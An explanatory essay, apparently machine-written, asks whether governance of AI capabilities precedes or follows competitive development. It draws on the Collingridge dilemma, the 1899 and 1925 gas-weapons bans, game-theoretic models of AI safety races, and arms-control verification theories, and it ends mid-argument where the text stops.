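# Does the governance of AI capabilities come before competitive development or follow from it?

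## The question and its terms

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and settled practices that constrain or direct artificial intelligence. It includes laws, treaties, export controls, a defence ministry's procurement rules, and the policies that an AI company writes for itself. Much of it concerns capabilities, meaning what a system can do, whether or not anyone has yet put it to use. In competitive development, states and companies build AI to match or outdo a rival. Governance and competition affect each other, and people disagree about which comes first.

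On one common view, competition comes first. Rivals develop a technology, deploy it, and write rules only once it is in use. In this develop-deploy-regulate sequence, governance is a consequence of competition. On the opposing view, governance comes first. Engineers already work under existing law, officials buy to existing standards, and everyone involved has some idea of what would be acceptable. Those ideas are norms, meaning shared expectations about acceptable conduct, whether or not they are written down. A historian who counts only treaties will miss the unwritten norms and so will tend to find that governance came late.

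### Three meanings of "first"

Calling governance a "precursor" or a "consequence" of development can be a claim about time, cause or definition. A claim about time is that the rule is older or younger than the thing it governs. A claim about cause is that the rule changed the direction of development, or that development brought the rule about. A claim about definition goes further, holding that the rule is part of what engineers built, or that lawmakers later wrote the rule in terms taken from the finished technology.

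The claim about definition is the least familiar. For example, the specification for a military drone might require a human operator to approve each strike. The approval screen, the radio link and part of the operator's training would exist because of that requirement, and a drone without them would be a different system.

| Claim about governance | What would count for it | What would count against it |
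|---|---|---|
| Precursor in time | A rule covering the technology predates the first working version | A working version existed before any rule covered it |
| Consequence in time | No rule applied at first use, and a new one followed | Officials applied an older rule from the outset |
| Precursor as a cause | Developers dropped or redirected work, and their records give the rule as the reason | Development ran the same course with the rule and without it |
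| Consequence as a cause | Negotiators acted because of harm already done or a rival's deployment | Negotiators reached the same rule with nothing yet deployed |
| Precursor in definition | Without the rule, engineers would have built a different thing | Engineers finished the design and added compliance afterwards |
| Consequence in definition | Lawmakers copied their categories from systems in service | Lawmakers took their categories from older law, and designers had to meet them |

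Several of these can hold for one technology at once. Dates are the easiest to establish, but they prove the least about cause. A company that expects a law next year may redesign its product this year, so a later rule can explain an earlier design. States also readily renounce weapons they never wanted, in which case an early rule does not cause the restraint that follows. Evidence about cause has to come from comparisons or from records of why people made their decisions.

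### Why rules might come late

The best-known argument for expecting late regulation is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, Collingridge wrote, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that early knowledge is lacking because a young technology is still changing and its effects become evident only as people turn it into products, deploy it and build it into economic life. The article also points out that the dilemma assumes a normal order of events, in which technology comes before effects and effects before control. Citing the dilemma as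 proof that regulation comes last therefore partly assumes the conclusion.

Collingridge did not think early control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his argument, much of which is about keeping technology corrigible, or open to correction when mistakes appear. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate error. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few large units tied to expensive infrastructure. Experience with similar technologies can also fill some of the gaps in knowledge about a new one. These are tasks for the development stage, so his remedy for the dilemma is a kind of early governance.

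*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) applies the dilemma to relations between states. In this theory, a strong early agreement is hard to reach because states are uncertain about a new technology and unequally able to build it. Agreement gets easier with time, but by then states have adapted to the existing rules and equipment and have little reason to depart from them ("lock-in"). The theory predicts that rules will grow stronger over the years while their content barely changes. Its two cases, nuclear power and synthetic biology, illustrate the argument more than they test it. If the prediction is right, even weak early rules matter a good deal, because later negotiators inherit them.

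The pacing problem is a simpler claim, that technology changes faster than law. Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of new weapons, gave an example in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. At talks in Geneva that August, a European Union delegate warned that advances in autonomous warfare could "outpace our ability to uphold international law". Lawmakers may be slow even when they know exactly what they want. The claim assumes that existing law doesn't cover new technology. But general rules, such as the old prohibition of poison, may already apply, and an experiment on whether old rules cover new weapons has challenged the assumption.

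### Before, during and after use

Renic proposed dividing the timing of weapons regulation into three stages, instead of just "early" and "late", in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2020), an Oxford seminar by the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs. Regulation *ex ante* comes before anyone has used the weapon in battle, regulation *in media res* comes while the weapon is new and in use but not widely, and regulation *post facto* comes after wide use over a sustained period.

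The scale measures timing relative to a weapon's first use in battle, regardless of when development began. A treaty signed a week before that first use would count as ex ante, even after twenty years of laboratory work. Such a treaty would refute the claim that rules follow deployment, but not the claim that they follow development. In the ICRC post, Renic advised campaigners to aim for roughly that moment. States tend to dismiss a distant weapon as science fiction, as they did with blinding lasers until shortly before the 1995 ban. Renic therefore expected campaigners to do best in a "viability window", when a battle-ready version is imminent but no army has yet fought with it.

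### Competition without an arms race

Competitive development is a broader category than an arms race. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military AI was competitive development but not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, driven by their rivalry rather than by domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace considered real growth of 4 to 5 percent a year normal. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

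Scharre allowed that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capabilities and policy, but he thought the arms race label failed on spending. Bloomberg Government put American defence research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Wallace's test is about growth rather than share, but the figure still supports Scharre's point, because doubling the $5 billion would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of the whole budget. However, the figure covers only one country and one year, and Scharre conceded that AI spending is hard to count and that other scholars define arms races differently. The part of his argument that has aged best is that AI resembles electricity more than a missile, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons.

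Scharre instead saw a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Armies might automate more of their operations to keep up with a faster opponent, until events moved too quickly for people to make the decisions. They might also field systems before testing them properly. Scharre's precedent for this was the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows how haste affects testing, but it is an inference that rivalry between states would cause the same haste.

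Scharre also compared war with financial markets, where regulators introduced automatic trading halts for sudden crashes. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on similar halts themselves. None of this requires unusual military budgets, so a finding that no arms race exists does not settle how strongly competition affects the rules.

### Gas shells, 1899 to 1925

The history of poison gas shows how much the answer depends on the chosen starting point. At a peace conference in The Hague on 29 July 1899, governments agreed in the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899) not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration was binding only in wars between its parties, and it ceased to be binding once a non-party joined the fighting.

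The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, gave as one reason for voting no that no army had such a shell in practical use. Holls (1900) reprinted his statement in *The Peace Conference at The Hague*. Mahan argued that delegates were voting in ignorance, since nobody knew whether gas shells would prove decisive or needlessly cruel, and that critics had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. He said people could "vote intelligently on the subject" only after someone had successfully produced a gas shell. His argument anticipated the knowledge half of Collingridge's dilemma by 81 years. It also supported the develop-deploy-regulate sequence, or at least its first step. According to Heller's *Chemical Warfare in World War I* (1984), Secretary of State John Hay had instructed Mahan that nobody should restrict American inventiveness in new weapons. The United States cast the only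 vote against. Treaty papers held by the FCDO (1907), the British foreign ministry, record that Britain made its support conditional on unanimity and did not join until August 1907.

Armies used gas anyway. According to Faith's *Gas Warfare*, in 1914-1918-online, the French began using tear-gas grenades in August 1914 and the Germans first fired irritant shells that October, both with little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. Over the whole war, artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas, and France, Germany, Britain and the United States together counted about 496,000 gas casualties. In June 1925 governments signed a new ban, the Geneva Protocol (*Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*), which covered the use of gas by projectile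 or any other means and added bacteriological warfare.

If the history starts in August 1914, the order is develop, deploy, regulate, because armies used gas and governments then banned it. If it starts in 1899, a rule came first, followed by use and a wider rule. Starting in 1865 changes the order again. That year, according to an old *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry reproduced by StudyLight, French experimenters tried asphyxiating shells on dogs in front of Napoleon III, who stopped the trials as contrary to the "law of nations". In this version, development preceded the treaty, and a norm preceded both. The legal commentary on lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the declaration as an application of customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering. On Renic's scale, the 1899 text is ex ante and the 1925 text post facto, at least for gas,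 but the 1925 text came early for bacteriological weapons, which no army had yet used on a large scale. The dates are undisputed, but the order depends on whether the question is about treaties or norms, and about gas shells or poison in general.

Evidence about cause is thinner, and mixed. The clearest instance of restraint is British. Sinnott wrote in a 1994 article on HistoryNet that between 1907 and 1914 the British government considered a shell combining explosive with tear gas, judged that it met the letter of the declaration but broke its spirit, and decided against using it. The German case is harder to interpret. Germany used cylinders, which are not projectiles, but supply may explain that choice better than the treaty does. Sinnott reports that Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the attack, had first suggested gas rounds for trench mortars. The army lacked the capacity to make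 them, while chlorine and commercial tanks were at hand. The *Introduction* (2017) to a history of chemical warfare adds that the participants used loopholes in the Hague rules after the war to justify what they had done, which makes their legal arguments poor evidence of their motives in 1915. Vec (2017), in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, stresses the doctrine of military necessity, under which an emergency was supposed to override international law.

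The 1899 declaration against gas weapons did affect how people reacted when gas was used. Six days after the gas attack at Ypres, Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, quoted the declaration against Germany in the House of Lords, according to a newspaper report kept by the National Library of New Zealand. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, argues that the 1899 ban is a large part of why any use of gas caused controversy, even against soldiers, while other weapons drew special revulsion only for particular uses, such as attacks on civilians. Price also thinks the ban was easy to agree on because nobody yet had the weapon, which limits how much restraint anyone can credit to the ban. Nonproliferation E-Learning's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules* traces the 1925 Protocol both to public fear after the wartime use of gas and to the precedent of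 1899.

In an earlier article, *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), Price argued that explaining the taboo requires understanding the meanings that made chemical weapons a separate category. Mahan had seen no such category. He told the conference that it was illogical to be tender about choking men with gas if a navy could sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred of them.

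## Models of technology races

Formal models let researchers compare how players would act with and without a rule. The historical record cannot show, for example, whether armies in the First World War would have used different weapons without the 1899 declaration. The modeller specifies the players, their choices and how much they value each outcome, then works out what they would do in each case. In many race models, the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

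### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. In this model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

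A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it does 1/*n* of the time, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

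*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. A larger μ raises safety, because when capabilities differ widely, skimping on safety rarely changes which team wins.

### A worked example

With two teams, and μ and *e* both equal to 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If an outside authority enforced full safety on both teams, each would still win half the time, but there would be no disasters, and the expected payoff would double to 0.5.

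The rule would not last without enforcement. If one team obeys it, the other does best by cutting its own safety to about 0.82, and then wins two races in three.

| Situation | Safety levels | Chance of disaster | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Enforced rule | 1 and 1 | 0% | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| One team obeys, the other cheats | 1 and 0.82 | 12% | 0.33 and 0.54 |

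The obedient team's best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70. Successive best replies then fall to 0.62, 0.57 and so on towards 0.5, which Armstrong and colleagues call a ratchet. But cheating gains a team only about 0.04, so even a small expected penalty would deter it.

Under the same formula, both teams choose full safety on their own if enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, so a rule would have no effect.

### What rivals know about each other

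Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ raised to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has reason to cut corners on safety, and when capabilities are public, so does a leader with a rival close behind.

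This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for a race between two states. The payoffs are the same, but performance, again capability minus safety, now determines only each state's probability of winning. A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises that probability. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of victory when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 10, and more than 99 percent when *m* is 50.

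More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. In the main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. States that know neither their own capability nor their rival's are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

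Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with two historical cases. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. As an example of the opposite, a wide and publicly known gap, they cite the countries that stayed out of the nuclear weapons race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty is itself a form of governance, and it offered civilian nuclear technology in exchange for restraint, so the effect of information can't be separated from the effect of governance in this case.

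### When a rule suppresses useful risk

In the models so far, more safety makes the players better off. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) allowed for races in which caution does more harm than good. They used a model because data on the technology's effects did not yet exist, as the Collingridge dilemma implies.

In this model, two developers need *W* rounds of work to achieve supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, they choose to develop safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed *s*. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Each round earns a modest benefit, and the winner takes a large final prize. A monitor may also catch an unsafe developer and cancel its earnings for that round.

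These developers copy whichever strategy has been doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. The three strategies are to always act safely, to always act unsafely, and to start safely and then match the other developer's last move.

If victory is near, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Both would be better off safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

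For a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, developers choose speed and are better off for it, so a rule requiring safety would suppress useful innovation. Above 78 percent, they choose safety without a rule. Between the thresholds, they choose speed even though it leaves them collectively worse off, and a safety rule improves the outcome only in this range. The range widens with more than two developers, because a larger group is more likely to include one that neglects safety.

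If victory is distant, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize, and developers can become too cautious. Safe strategies spread without intervention, sometimes even where the risk is low enough that faster work would yield more. In those cases, a regulator would improve welfare by monitoring less.

"Welfare" here means the average payoff of the developers. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a setback harms the other developers, and the thresholds in the short race did not change. Counting losses to people outside the race would lower the 33 percent threshold, perhaps substantially.

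The form of the rule also matters. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises later work in which punishing all unsafe behaviour reduced it in the middle range but also stopped beneficial risk-taking elsewhere. Punishing only developers that broke a voluntary promise to be safe avoided most of that damage.

Some experimental evidence supports these models' assumption that players use conditional strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of a similar two-player game, a race of at least five rounds with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Unsafe development always earns more in the current round, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded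 to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. However, a laboratory game leaves out the engineers, lawyers and officials who share such decisions in a real organisation.

### Racing to advanced AI

Models from 2026 deal more directly with companies building the most capable AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

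*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a rule might achieve. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps its business and may win a commercial prize, which is more likely the earlier it finishes.

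Labs following a shared rule that maximises their joint payoff would delay another month if doing so cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would delay only for a cut of at least 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and would lose ground by waiting.

| Arrangement | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
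|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of the contest so that labs would choose a 50 percent risk. The comparison between rows is therefore the useful result. If the racing risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent.

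One lab acting alone achieves much less. If it slows to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow only to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces the risk only partly. When every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs race harder, but the risk still falls from 75 to about 54 percent.

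The case for delay depends on safety research continuing to make progress in the meantime. Without that progress, in Gan's model, racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to, because delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems.

Companies might also restrain themselves without any rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than full speed. When the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

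The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping a safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between those values, both are equilibria. For example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1.

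The range between the cutoffs is relevant to whether norms can come first. In that range, two pairs of firms with identical technology and profits could behave differently, because each firm's best choice depends on how it expects its rival to respond. A shared expectation of restraint could then cause restraint without a law to enforce it. The mathematics shows that such an expectation would hold, but not how firms would come to share it.

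Restraint of this kind depends on seeing what the rival is doing. A firm that can keep new capabilities secret until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of hazard, a long enough period of secrecy makes restraint unsustainable. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators track progress inside companies. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals adds to the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to one another. When players can respond, they can also use that knowledge to reward restraint and answer breaches.

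*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that self-interest can lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, a front-runner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium. Racing improves a state's odds of winning but reduces safety. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. If that advantage is modest, a state has little reason to accept more danger for better odds.

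### Regulating while the harms are still unknown

Race models usually assume that the players know how dangerous the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, drop that assumption and do not model a race. In their model, businesses in many sectors choose between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may prove harmful, and society learns about the danger over time.

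In the paper's model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and then accelerating. Sectors where misuse would do little damage should adopt first. The *Online Appendix* (2024) gives a formula for the level of potential damage below which a sector should switch to the new technology. That level rises as society comes to think a disaster is less likely and as the new technology's productivity advantage grows.

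If the possible damage from a technology is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption. This result runs against the usual argument for haste. A more productive technology is worth more, but a disaster would also do more damage, so it becomes more valuable to learn about the danger before adoption.

Without regulation, businesses adopt AI too quickly when they do not bear all the damage they may cause. Restricting every sector equally helps but is not generally enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the policy conclusion is to tax machine learning and limit its use in particular sectors.

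In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, the economist Joshua Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, do better than advance restrictions in many circumstances. Regulating late may therefore be a deliberate choice rather than a failure to keep up. But "late" is ambiguous here, because a court awards damages after an accident under a law that may predate the product. Liability also works poorly for the catastrophes in Gans's model, because they would leave no solvent company to sue.

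### Where the rule comes from

Most of these models include a rule without modelling how it comes about. Gan compares a race with a common rule but does not model how the labs would adopt one, and the worked example simply assumes its full-safety rule. This is a reasonable way to learn what a rule would do, but it gives no evidence on whether real rules arrive before a race, during it or after a disaster. Separate models address why rivals so often fail to agree on limits.

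The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that existing models of technology races are largely limited to arms races and winner-takes-all contests. It notes that regulatory scrutiny and users' expectations can also influence how developers design their systems. When they do, governance and technology change together, and a model that fixes the technology first and adds the rule afterwards omits the effect of governance on design.

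The models implicitly include some rules. The size of the winner's prize, for example, depends partly on patent and competition law. In the model by Han and colleagues, unsafe developers save time by skipping precautionary requirements and ethical approvals. Someone must have written those requirements before developers could skip them, but the model starts after that point.

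## When rivals agree to limits

A modeller can impose a rule that would leave every racer better off, but rival states have to agree on one themselves. When they do, it is usually through arms control, meaning an agreement that limits the development, possession or use of weapons. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call such agreements the exception. States usually compete without formal or informal limits.

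Arms agreements can apply at different stages, from a weapon's development to its use. Nonproliferation agreements restrict access to the underlying technology, bans prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling a weapon, limitation treaties cap numbers, and other agreements restrict use in war. The same agreement can take effect after some members have built a weapon but before others have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came more than twenty years after the first atomic bomb, but most of the states that joined it had never built one.

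Three theories of why rivals rarely agree to limits, or agree late, all concern what rivals can learn about each other. They differ on whether waiting makes agreement easier.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Arming is expensive, and two rivals that cut their forces in step could keep the same balance of power for less money. Rivals rarely do this, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that explanation incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. They argue that the obstacle is the other information inspectors gain. For example, someone who searches a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

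In their model, one state can pay *k* to try to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed at once, the rival detects it with probability τ, which is higher if the state admits inspectors. An agreement saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict. That saving, *S*, is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The state will not cheat in secret if

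δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than after punishment for cheating, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which rises if the state can arm quickly or if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power. τ also has a maximum, because beyond some degree of openness the rival would gain more by exploiting what its inspectors had learned than by keeping the agreement. In a hypothetical case, if compliance required inspections with a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating, but the inspected state could safely accept only a 40 percent chance, no agreement would be possible, although both sides would gain from one. If inspections revealed nothing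 of military value, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Iraq is the clearest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. To confirm the suspension, the inspectors would have needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and protected Saddam. The United States was meanwhile helping Saddam's opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

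Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The recordings are good evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspections, but it is less certain that this would have prevented the war, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to invade.

Their other two settings are the Cold War and the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars. Most agreements from these periods covered weapons that each side could count without inspectors, such as battleships and missiles in fixed silos. The three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how much they matter but does not mean that the trade-off explains 40 percent of failures. It is also hard to tell a real security risk from an excuse. By the late 1980s,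 Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

The theory implies that a ban on a weapon is especially hard to monitor before the weapon is developed, and that limits get easier once there is something large to count. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter more when none are allowed. A ban on an undeveloped weapon is also a limit of zero, and the site to watch may be a small laboratory instead of a shipyard.

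Agreements have become more common over time, and most date from the second half of the twentieth century. Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping helped by letting states check on each other without inspectors. If so, some limits came late because rivals had no earlier way to verify compliance, whether or not anyone had foreseen the harm.

Visibility also affects which part of development an agreement covers. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a bomb is quicker and takes less space, and a state can disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing on a military base. The nuclear agreement with Iran therefore gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but none to the bases where explosives testing had reportedly taken place.

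### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Checking compliance is harder when a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. But in *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that some dual-use technologies are much easier to control than others. They consider two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, a rival needs more information to detect cheating, and when integration is high, inspectors are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

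Germany after the First World War shows how hard it can be to separate military from civilian production. The Versailles treaty limited German arms production, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Allied inspectors had to separate general machinery from machinery made especially for war, and found this difficult. Coe and Vaynman cite the same inspections as evidence that close supervision could work, since British and French officials thought it had. Both accounts may be right, because defeated Germany had to accept intrusive inspections of a kind that Britain refused for itself.

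To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies of the industrial age. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets from 1970 and on early space technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
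| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Agreements in many cases, often with no inspections or only restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | No agreements on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or later space technology; one weak agreement on later biotechnology |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, a ban with no system for verifying that parties comply. They count the convention as support for the theory because it is weak. That is reasonable if the theory is about what kinds of agreement work, but the convention still shows that states can ban a technology in the dead zone.

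In this theory, waiting can make agreement easier or harder. Early satellites were few and had narrow purposes, and American officials were confident that they could identify a Soviet bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the 1970s, military and civilian spacecraft were harder to tell apart, since a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and businesses were also using satellites for many more purposes. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviet side asked that the American Space Shuttle be counted as such a weapon, and the United States refused.

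Long-range rockets developed in the opposite direction. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. Later it put missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe credit this separation for the missile limits of the 1970s, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened within a decade, so this case alone cannot show how much each contributed.

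Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military AI would look much like civilian AI to anyone without access to its inner workings, and both armies and businesses are likely to use AI for many tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on both theories and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military AI infeasible too, but they think states could restrict specific uses. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about conduct instead of possession. Such rules need less inspection, but states can respond to a breach only after the damage has occurred.

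### Learning too late that a lead is short

*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019), a working paper revised in May 2026, deals more directly with timing. Arms control mostly concerns technologies that at least one side already has, even though states can sometimes foresee the harm a new technology might do. Canfil attributes this delay to secrecy. States hide their work so that others cannot copy it, which also makes it hard to judge who is ahead and by how much. By the time the leading state discovers that a rival is close behind, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. An early ban therefore appeals only to a leader with unusual foresight and reason to suspect that its lead will be short.

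Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader values sole possession of a new weapon at 10, shared possession at −5 and a joint ban at 0. If the rival catches up with probability *p*, developing the weapon is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 10 − 15*p*. The leader therefore prefers a ban only if *p* is above two-thirds. At *p* = 0.3, development is worth 5.5, so the leader goes ahead. If it later learns that *p* is 0.9, development is worth −3.5 and the ban looks better, but the weapon may already exist.

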